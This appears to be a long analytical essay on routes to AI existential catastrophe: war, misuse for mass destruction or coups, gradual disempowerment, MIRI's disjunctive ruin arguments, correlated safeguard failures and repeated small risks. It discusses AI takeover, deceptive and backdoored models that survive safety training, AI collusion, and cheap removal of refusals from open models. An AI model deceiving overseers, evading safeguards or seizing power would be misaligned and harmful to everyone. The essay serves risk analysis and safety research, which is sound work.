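Another objection is that a terrible war might not be an existential catastrophe. Nielsen acknowledges that experts disagree about whether even a full nuclear exchange could destroy humanity. Martin's example scenario, a war between the US and China over Taiwan and the development of advanced AI, therefore includes lethal biological weapons, swarms of drones and new kinds of nuclear weapon. Martin considers war the biggest of the threats he examines, because it has clear ways of doing enormous damage and far more precedent than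 an AI takeover. But no past war has permanently ended humanity's prospects. For competition to be enough to cause an existential catastrophe through war, AI would have to make weapons much more destructive as well as making war more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower version. Companies that automate faster and spend less on safety grow at the expense of those that don't, and natural selection among AI systems favours selfish ones, which eventually displace people. This doesn't show that competition alone is sufficient, because selfish AI systems would be misaligned. If the systems stayed obedient, the pressure to automate would remain, but the danger would be gradual erosion.

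### Misuse: mass destruction by a few people

Nielsen (2025) thinks that too many people have reasoned about AI risk as if controlling AI were the same as being safe from it. He assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence, and imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking it to design and help release a deadly virus. If the AI does as its user wants, that is the whole problem. The argument has five steps:

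1. There is some cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nielsen calls it a "recipe for ruin", and Bostrom calls the idea that such things exist the *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.
2. AI discovers it, or makes it easy enough for a small group to use.
3. Somebody wants to use it.
4. That person gets hold of an AI that will help.
5. Society's defences fail.

The third step is the easiest to support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had over 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the end of the world. Nielsen cites a historian's statement that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill more than four million people. Yet the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The difference between those numbers suggests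 that competence matters a great deal, even for a group with a motive and a lethal substance. Nielsen thinks AI would give that competence to far more people than have it now.

The obvious objection to the fourth step is that developers train their AI to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen replies that such training is easy to undo. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training for an openly available model, and it became much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Some groups won't want the restrictions at all, and Nielsen expects armed forces to be among them. More fundamentally, he expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding the world as well as possible is a clear goal, whereas people will always disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

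The first step is much harder to establish. Nielsen says nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, though he thinks it very likely that superintelligent AI would find one. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of ordinary ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several who were working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Another candidate is a simple nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew of a design too simple to describe safely, and at least two people later produced plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, probably because the nuclear material is so hard to get. So the materials for a recipe that can end humanity have to be easy to get, as well as the knowledge, and AI helps much more directly with the knowledge.

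Nielsen thinks the best objection is to the fifth step: societies usually deal with new dangers as they arise, and this time they would have AI to help. He replies that new weapons might arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and that attacking can be much easier than defending, just as it's easier to start a fire than to put one out. He extends the comparison in *Which Future?*. People deal with fire through fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections and building codes, not by trying to make matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

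This is a good argument against relying on well-behaved AI, but it also shows that defence can work if people pay for it. Mass destruction by a few people is a sufficient route only if a recipe for ruin exists and AI makes it available before the defences are ready. Nielsen would probably agree, since he wants more people to work on defences and better institutions. He is particularly worried that alignment work makes AI more useful and so brings the dangerous capabilities sooner. He also objects to being described as worried about misuse and not about AI with its own goals, because he thinks the danger is the destructive power, whoever or whatever uses it.

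A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* missed the best reason for putting alignment first. The commenter argued that the kind of defences Nielsen favours only delay catastrophe, while an aligned superintelligence could protect the world indefinitely and far better than any human institution. Nielsen considers something like this in a postscript. He says that unless one organisation uses its aligned superintelligence to achieve total dominance, others will build their own, and some of them will want different things. The commenter's solution may therefore require someone to have overwhelming power over everyone else.

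### Misuse: seizure of power by a few people

An owner with overwhelming power could prevent terrorists from building a weapon, but then nothing would protect people from the owner. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) discusses a version of this danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

Seizing and holding power has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to administer the country, and enough people have to keep working. If many of them refuse, the attempt fails. A president, a general or the head of an AI company would no longer need their cooperation if they controlled AI systems that always obeyed and could fight, administer and keep the economy going. The same systems could watch for opposition and stop it from organising. If this AI were also far ahead of everyone else's, whoever controlled it could go on to dominate other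 countries. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that censorship and mass surveillance by AI could concentrate power irreversibly.

Martin describes three ways in which AI could lead to global totalitarianism. It might give totalitarian states a military and economic advantage, which they use to conquer other states. It might make persuasion and surveillance so effective that such states spread without conquest. Or governments might introduce intrusive surveillance to stop people from using AI to make terrible weapons, and then keep extending it, even if no one set out to become a dictator.

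Martin rates the plausibility of all this as low. Totalitarian states are rare, and he thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely and would not be an existential catastrophe. But the rarity of such states is weak evidence about a world with advanced AI, because every past regime depended on human cooperation, and the argument is that future ones might not. The regime would also have to be both global and permanent, which is a bigger difficulty for the argument. One country's dictator would still have foreign rivals, who might also have powerful AI. Assuming that only one group has such AI mostly removes this difficulty, but then the conclusion follows largely from that assumption.

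A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem for anyone planning one. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, which would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. This is a reason to expect some attempted coups to turn into AI takeovers. It doesn't weaken the argument that misuse alone is enough for catastrophe, because if the misalignment route were closed, the plotters would be right to trust the AI.

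The better objection is that well-designed AI wouldn't help with a coup. Developers could train it to obey lawful instructions and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. That could stop a general who buys AI from a company, but it's less reassuring if the plotters run the company, because they decide what the AI learns to refuse. Outsiders would then need a way to inspect the training, and enough power to stop it if they found something wrong.

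### Gradual erosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that make up society. Economies, cultures and states respond to what people want partly because they need people to work, to create and to support them. If AI can do these things instead, the systems will no longer need people and may stop responding to what people want.

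The change could happen like this:

1. Employers replace people with AI in one job after another.
2. Most people's work stops being worth much, so they have less money and less bargaining power.
3. Governments depend on AI for their tax revenue, administration and defence, and have less reason to listen to their citizens.
4. AI produces more and more of the culture that shapes what people believe and want.
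5. By the time people want to reverse the change, they have no effective way to do it.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, imagine a government that raises 100 units of tax, 70 from people's wages and 30 from companies. If everyone went on strike, it would lose at least 70% of its revenue, so it has to take them seriously. After AI has taken over most work, the government raises 200 units, of which 5 come from wages and the rest from companies that employ hardly anyone. A general strike would now cost it about 2.5% of its revenue. The citizens have lost most of their leverage, even though the country is richer and its laws haven't changed.

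Gradual risk can also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a series of disruptions, like the one on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list, that ends when a critical event causes a catastrophe. In one of the paper's pathways, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The version with a critical event is less clearly a sufficient route, because the event might be a war, pandemic or attack that belongs to one of the other routes.

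Martin's main doubt is that he sees no obvious way for the decay of society to lead to existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons. This is a fair criticism of scenarios with misinformation, unrest and unemployment, since societies have recovered from all of these. It's less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a permanent loss of influence would itself be an existential catastrophe. They still have to show that the loss would be permanent, which is hard.

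A second criticism is that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in the gradual scenarios it examines, including Kulveit and colleagues'. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance, but small advances would still have to continue until AI could replace people almost everywhere. An interruption halfway would leave many people with jobs, money and votes that still count, and would give them time to react, though it wouldn't automatically restore the influence they had already lost.

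The most direct objection is that people could use obedient AI to protect their own influence. Citizens could vote to tax AI companies and share out the income, or ask AI for advice on keeping their institutions democratic. The reply is that obedient AI serves its owner's goals. A company's AI helps the company cut costs and a ministry's AI helps the ministry run smoothly, but neither has the job of making sure that people in general still matter. Citizens who want to change this need a government that listens to them, so they would have to act while the government still needs to listen.

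Whether gradual erosion is enough therefore depends heavily on how fast it happens. The slower it is, the more chances people have to notice and stop it while their votes and work still count. Kulveit and colleagues think people can get through the danger if they anticipate it, but that this would take a lot of research, international coordination and regulation. Each country would also have to be willing to automate more slowly than its neighbours. If nobody acts in time because they fear those neighbours, then gradual erosion has depended on competition to cause the catastrophe.

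## The view that survival requires many things to go right

A disjunctive case can also be about misalignment alone. It starts from the claim that surviving very capable AI requires many separate achievements, and that failing at any one of them is enough for catastrophe.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that most possible outcomes are ruin and that survival is a narrow target. He was responding to people who had assumed he thought humanity would have to be unlucky for catastrophe to happen. He put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

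### Soares's requirements

Soares sorts the things that must go right into three groups:

- *The state of the world.* There must be some way of using AGI that would stop anyone else from destroying the world, and it must not need a more capable system than developers can align (that is, give the goals they intend). A leading organisation must know of this plan, accept it and have time to carry it out. That probably means either that one organisation is years ahead or that all its rivals are very cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
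- *Technical alignment.* People must be working on alignment as a central part of building AGI, and working productively. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Either their work must be easy to divide among many people or they must have a lot of time, and they must do much of it before there is an AGI to study.
- *The conduct of organisations.* The teams that get AGI first must care about alignment in the right way. Their managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Staff must notice warning signs and have enough standing to be heard. The team must not split up or leak its technology, and it must keep its insights to itself, since a leak could cut a lead of three years to six months.

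Soares calls this a very rough model and doesn't claim that the list is complete. The list has 16 requirements, and his conclusion can follow even if each one is likely to be met. If each had an 87% chance of being met, given that humanity had met the ones before it, the chance of meeting all 16 would be about 11%.

He also admits that not all of the requirements are strictly necessary. A very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team, for example, and people might avoid the problem, perhaps by learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. Possibilities like these keep the chance of survival above some minimum, however long the list of requirements gets.

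The figure of over 90% leaves out misuse. Soares thinks that people who had cleared all these hurdles would probably be reasonable about what they did next. The omission makes little difference to his total. If misalignment has a 90% chance of causing ruin, even a 30% chance of disaster from misuse in the remaining cases would add just 3 percentage points. Misuse matters much more to someone who expects alignment to succeed. Soares includes competition only as something that reduces the time for alignment work, so he treats it as a cause of misalignment and not as a separate route to catastrophe.

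### Competence as a shared cause

Soares had warned critics of the case for AI risk not to multiply the probabilities of many steps as if they were independent, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He expected readers to accuse him of making the same mistake in his own argument about survival.

He answers that the requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the chances of meeting each one. Meeting one would be evidence that humanity can meet the others, because all of them depend on its competence. No matter how many problems he lists, he can't reasonably put the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

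As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it has a 99% chance of meeting each requirement. Otherwise it has a 60% chance of meeting each. The average chance of meeting any one requirement is then 63.9%.

| Requirements | Chance of survival if they were independent | Chance of survival with shared competence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08% | 8.5% |
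| 32 | 0.00006% | 7.2% |

Doubling the list hardly changes the right-hand column, because nearly all of the answer comes from the 10% chance that humanity is competent. So although Soares presents his case as a list of requirements, it depends much more on his view of human competence than on the list.

His main evidence for that view is the American response to Covid-19, in which the federal government banned private testing, seized protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to wear it. He therefore doubts that a small AI disaster would lead people to act sensibly. But the same government authorised a vaccine within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, so the evidence is more mixed than he suggests. It also covers only one country and one disease.

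Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of what MIRI's writers say, shares some of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed there was a risk. Soares adds that people tend to be most hopeful about the part of the problem they know least, with technical researchers assuming that policy will solve the problem and policy experts assuming that engineers will.

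### Which difficulties are separate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, covers Soares's second group of requirements in a much longer list, *AGI Ruin* (2022). Most of its 43 numbered items are reasons he thinks alignment will fail. He sets a low standard for success, and would accept an AGI that carries out some enormously powerful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

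As with the four routes, two difficulties are separate only if one could still cause a catastrophe after the other is solved. By this test, many of the 43 difficulties are not separate.

Six items in a row on Yudkowsky's list, for instance, are about the move from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill people and then correcting it, so they must train it while it is too weak to do much harm and hope that its good behaviour lasts. A stronger AI will have options that the weaker one lacked, such as escaping or replacing its makers, and some problems appear only then. He guesses that an AI's tendency to deceive its makers is about average in how early it appears, which would mean that about half of all alignment problems first appear after the AI can hide them. These items describe one failure, in which alignment learned in safe conditions doesn't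 carry over to dangerous ones. A training method whose results did carry over would deal with most of them together.

Other problems are separate. One is that an AI may not learn the goal that its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans developed other desires and then invented contraception. Another is that the reward itself may be wrong. An AI that learned exactly the goal of getting rewards would do best by taking control of them, like the agent that tampers with the camera in the indestructible box example. Solving the first problem would therefore leave the second in place, and might make it worse, since the AI would pursue the flawed reward more faithfully.

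Items about the difficulty of seeing inside an AI describe the lack of a safeguard against bad goals. An AI whose workings nobody understands causes a catastrophe only if it also has dangerous goals, so a fault tree would put these two conditions under an AND gate. Yudkowsky points out that the safeguard would be incomplete anyway, because knowing that an AI was planning to kill everyone would not tell its developers how to build an equally capable one that wasn't.

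Elsewhere the list describes two alternative ways to succeed. Developers could build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that it could safely ignore anyone who tried to stop it. Or they could build one that has different goals but lets people correct it and switch it off. Yudkowsky thinks the first approach fails because human values are too complicated to teach on the first try, and the second because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. Either approach would be enough if it worked, so here ruin requires both to fail.

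Yudkowsky often calls an item sufficient on its own, which makes the list look more disjunctive than it is. He usually means that the item would defeat a naive alignment proposal. That need not lead to catastrophe, because developers could switch to a better proposal.

Counting one difficulty as several can greatly inflate an estimate of the chance of ruin. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team recorded how far they agreed with each argument on the list. Suppose someone did the same and thought that each of six arguments had a 50% chance of being right. The chance of ruin would be 98.4% if the arguments were independent and any one of them being right was enough for ruin, but only 50% if all six described the same failure.

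Yudkowsky says the separate failures are lethal almost entirely because people have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time that a misaligned AI would be able to kill everyone. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. Christiano objects that this framing plays down how much people can learn from earlier attempts that are not critical. He also doubts that humanity must rely on what Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*, one drastic use of AGI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. If Christiano is right on both points, much of the list would become weaker at the same time, because developers would have more chances to find their own mistakes and more ways to contain those of others.

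### Bensinger's ten reasons

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gives a shorter list of ten claims in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He says that the probability of catastrophe could be high even if some of the claims were false. He also says that each difficulty could be manageable in isolation, but he thinks the combination leaves humanity in "a very dark situation".

Some of the reasons on the list are premises that the argument needs, such as that AGI able to do science as well as humans will quickly become much better at it, and that AGI will probably arrive within decades. Bensinger says he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, so a single fact about timing could outweigh most of the other nine reasons. Other reasons overlap. Bensinger says that nobody knows how to do alignment, and two of his other reasons largely explain that claim. They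 are that current AI is opaque and that developers have no clear path to several abilities they would need, such as checking what an AI is thinking about.

He is more convincing when he describes the claim that AI will surpass human scientists as disjunctive. An AI could pull ahead because it is faster, because it is better at mathematics, or because its makers can give it more hardware, and any one of these might be enough. For AI to stay level with human scientists for a long time, all of these advantages would have to be missing or small.

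### When safeguards share their failures

Correlation makes survival more likely in Soares's model because humanity needs every step to go right. It makes survival less likely when any one of several safeguards would be enough. Suppose there are two safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working. If both must work, the chance of survival is 25% when they are independent and 50% when they always succeed or fail together. If one is enough, those chances are 75% and 50%.

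Developers hope to be in the second situation. They plan to use several imperfect methods so that one can catch what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. Foom's *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack* reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all committed to this approach in published safety documents. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

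Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers refuse to accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance;
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
- AI learns early in its development to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task makes an AI behave badly in general;
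- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous elsewhere.

For each technique they then judged which of these conditions might cause it to fail:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
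| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person judges | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and alters the patterns inside an AI that stand for ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Explains and predicts things without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

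The first three techniques are the cheapest to use, and they share five of the seven conditions. All three adjust an AI that has already learned most of its abilities from enormous amounts of text, so any problems that process creates affect all of them. Using all three together might therefore be little better than using one.

The two techniques at the bottom look safest, but Dung and Mai think companies are unlikely to pay for them because of the risk of falling behind. They also write that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, which would raise its count to four conditions, and that Scientist AI could fail if AI became capable enough, which would raise its count to two.

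They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since only the last condition on the list clearly threatens both. The pair could still fail under the other six, because when a condition defeats one technique, the other has to prevent a disaster by itself, and nobody has yet shown that either can.

The analysis relies on judgement and doesn't estimate how likely any condition is, so it can't show how strongly the failures are correlated. Two techniques could share a weakness that almost never matters. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they suggest are promising because they work so differently from the techniques analysed. But they cite some experimental evidence that techniques can fail together, from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a hidden "backdoor" that made it behave badly only when a particular trigger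 appeared in its instructions. Combining human feedback, training on good examples and training on deliberately difficult cases did not remove the backdoor.

The blog post *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) is more optimistic about stacking safeguards. It accepts that the weakest assumption is probably that safeguards fail independently, because a powerful misaligned AI might break them all at once, but argues that the AI would not know exactly which safeguards it faced. This is a good reason to keep some of them secret, though an AI that has read the companies' published plans would know a fair amount. Secrecy also helps only against deliberate attacks. If good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, the safeguards that depend on it could all fail even if the AI doesn't know they exist.

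### Requirements already met and premises left out

One objection to Soares is that humanity has already met some of his requirements or very probably will. For example, companies that build advanced AI already employ people to work on alignment. One critic gave a chance of over 95% that a workable plan for using AGI exists, provided everything else on the list goes well.

Removing these two requirements does little by itself. With the other 14 still at 87% each, the chance of survival rises from about 11% to 14%. But if the others are also more likely than they look, at 95% each, the chance of meeting all 14 is about 49%. That large increase comes from a difference of eight percentage points per requirement, which nobody can measure.

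Another objection is that Soares relies on an unstated premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. One reader thought this quite unlikely, and also complained that Soares treats any failure of alignment as an existential catastrophe, when an AI might do things that people dislike without killing everyone. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is poor at science and mathematics, and that the AI program AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practice against itself. This leaves open whether such an advantage would let one AI defeat everyone else, but the argument needs the premise either way. Ruin requires both a failure of alignment, which could happen in any of several ways, and an AI that can win.

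A broader version of this objection compares AGI with a perpetual motion machine. We can be sure that such a machine won't work because the laws of physics rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of, not because someone could list dozens of ways for it to break. No comparable law rules out survival, and a list of things that must go right can't account for facts that its model leaves out. For example, progress in AI might stall for decades, strict regulation might arrive in time, or alignment might turn out to be easy.

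Another reader gave these possibilities chances of under 5%, under 10% and under 10%. These total less than 25%, so ruin would be more than 75% likely if nothing else could save humanity, but that doesn't justify a figure of 90%. The reader agreed with the critic that a figure above 95% was too high, but defended one above 50%.

Bensinger thinks the disjunctive framing only makes it easier to see how a reasonable person could arrive at a high probability of ruin when enough evidence points that way. He doesn't claim that it settles the matter, since NASA usually launches its rockets successfully even though a launch needs many things to go right at once. The rocket comparison also shows why the first critical try matters so much, since engineers could learn from rockets that exploded.

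His remaining reply concerns uncertainty about the whole model. In a conversation he reproduces, Aryeh Englander argues that anyone who takes seriously that more optimistic researchers may be right should lower their estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky answers that uncertainty doesn't help when success requires precise aim. If the first attempt at a flying machine faces basic obstacles to stable flight, recruiting more optimists with different theories won't make it fly. He adds that there would be optimists in every possible world, including the doomed ones, so their existence is no evidence of safety.

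That last point is right, but the quality of the optimists' arguments is still evidence. Suppose ruin is 99% likely if MIRI's picture is correct and 20% likely on average if one of the alternatives is correct. A person would then have to be about 89% sure of MIRI's picture to put the overall risk above 90%.

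## The view that small risks add up over many actors and systems

Soares and Yudkowsky think that the first AI able to kill everyone very probably will. Someone who thinks the risk from any single system is far smaller can still expect a catastrophe, because a small risk becomes large if it is repeated often enough. This could happen if AI gives thousands of people the means to do enormous harm, or if developers keep building new systems that each have a small chance of escaping control.

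The calculation for four independent routes at 10% each extends to any number of occasions. If a catastrophe could happen on $n$ independent occasions, each with the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Large values of $n$ can make even tiny risks matter:

| Risk on each occasion | 10 occasions | 100 occasions | 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
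| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When $p$ is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on the product $np$, because $(1-p)^n$ is very close to $e^{-np}$. Halving the number of occasions therefore lowers the total about as much as halving the risk on each. But once $np$ is well above 1, halving either lowers it very little. If each occasion carries a 1% risk, cutting 1,000 occasions to 500 lowers the total only from 99.996% to 99.3%.

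### People who would destroy if they could

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one, so continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world governs itself very differently. The two features of the present world that matter most here are that police can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something nearly everybody abhors, and that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

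Bostrom's main thought experiment concerns Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea, and before long any inventive science student could have built a bomb. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would then each have destroyed at least one city. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do so, whether out of hatred, as part of an extortion plot, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen, so among enough people it is nearly certain that someone will.

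For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that one person in a million would release a particular pathogen if they could. If 50,000 people have the skill to make it, the expected number who are both able and willing to release it is 0.05, and there is about a 5% chance that at least one such person exists. If AI gives the skill to 50 million people and the share who are willing stays the same, the expected number is 50, and at least one such person almost certainly exists.

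This calculation treats skill and motive as unrelated. Years of scientific training might put off people who want to kill everyone, or give their colleagues time to notice. If so, the first figure is too high, and AI makes an even bigger difference by removing the need for training. But the well-educated members of Aum Shinrikyo show that training doesn't reliably filter out such people.

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one use does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they can make only one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they can make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. The formula for the chance of at least one success therefore gives the risk to civilisation from the germ but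 not from the bombs, because hundreds of bombs would have to succeed to threaten civilisation.

Rare motives matter much less when there are only a few powerful actors. Bostrom points out that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do so, a handful of states with that ability would be little cause for worry. States become dangerous when ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival's attack, make striking first attractive. The argument from repetition therefore applies better to misuse by small groups than to competition between governments, where $n$ is small and the danger comes from a large $p$.

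Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His threshold, devastation, is also lower than existential catastrophe. It means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade. A world could suffer several such disasters and recover from each.

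### How long a civilisation lasts when many people could end it

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns the same idea into a model of survival over time. The question came from astronomy, where estimates of how many alien civilisations might be sending signals depend on how long such civilisations last. Sotos uses two quantities. $E$ is the number of people able to end civilisation, and $P$ is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for $y$ years is

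$$(1-P)^{E\,y}$$

Setting this to one half and solving for $y$ gives a median survival time of about $0.7/(E \times P)$ years.

Sotos puts $E$ at about 2 today, the number one gets by counting only the presidents of the United States and Russia. For comparison, almost 180,000 people have written five or more papers on genetics. Suppose each person who could end civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median survival time is then about 350,000 years with two such people and a little under four years with 180,000. For the median to be 1,000 years with 180,000 people, each person's yearly chance would have to be about one in 260 million.

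Those figures are alarming mainly because of the assumption that all 180,000 people could end civilisation. As far as anyone knows, writing five genetics papers doesn't give anyone that power, so 180,000 is a guess at how many people might have it if biology ever made it possible. Nobody can measure $P$ directly either, since hardly anyone has ever been in a position to make the choice. The model does show how small $P$ must be to keep the risk low once $E$ is large. Screening or good mental health care might make a person 100 times less likely to attempt mass murder, but a 10,000-fold increase in the number of capable people would still outweigh that improvement.

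### What sets the numbers today

AI can raise both the number of people who could cause a disaster and each one's chance of succeeding. The first effect depends partly on who controls the AI. Companies usually keep their strongest models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests, watch for suspicious ones and ban users. But the developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. No one can recall those copies, and as Esvelt's work showed, removing a model's refusals can be cheap.

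The lag between the strongest restricted models and the open-weight models that match them therefore limits how long people have to prepare defences. Suppose a company releases a model that could seriously help someone make a pathogen, and its safeguards stop all but 20 of the people who would misuse it. If an equally capable open-weight model appears a year later, the number who can get that help might rise from 20 to 2,000. The company's safeguards would have been worth having, but they would only have given other people a year to prepare. A judgement that the first model was safe enough is little help in estimating the risk after the second appears.

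AI also affects the chance that each person succeeds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised controlled trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody there told them how to do the work.

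The participants' five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap this small could easily be due to chance. The other results were more favourable to AI:

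- The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.
- They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial, put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

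AI was least helpful where the task needed exact information. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't spot the errors. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into capable virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also now more than a year old.

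It is unclear how closely the participants resemble the apocalyptic residual. A terrorist could spend years on the project, recruit a trained biologist, and use AI for more than four hours a day. But Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and never asked them to combine the separate tasks into one project. The researchers warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

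Even a modest benefit from AI could matter when many people try. Suppose 1,000 people attempt to make a pathogen and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.42, that figure rises to 13.2%, and with a multiplier at the top of the plausible range it rises to 23.0%. This assumes that a ratio from separate laboratory tasks carries over to a whole project, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out AI's effect on how many people try, which might be larger but which the trial could not measure. Someone who doesn't know where to begin may never start, and the AI group's clearest advantage was in getting started and progressing through the early steps.

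### One AI project after another

The critic of Soares who thought a workable plan for using AGI very likely to exist applies the same argument to AI systems. For one project to end in catastrophe, the critic thinks that four things must happen:

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|
| The AI pursues goals in a way that would give it reason to take over if they were the wrong goals | 35% |
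| Its developers fail to align it | 25% |
| It gets access to real-world resources anyway | 75% |
| It is powerful enough to succeed, perhaps with help from other AI systems | 80% |

Multiplying these gives a 5.25% risk of catastrophe from the first AGI project. Even much more pessimistic numbers (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%) give about 45%, so the first project would more likely than not be safe. But humanity has to avoid catastrophe with every project, and the critic estimates the combined risk from all of them at about 25%. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins the conditions within each project, and an OR gate joins the projects.

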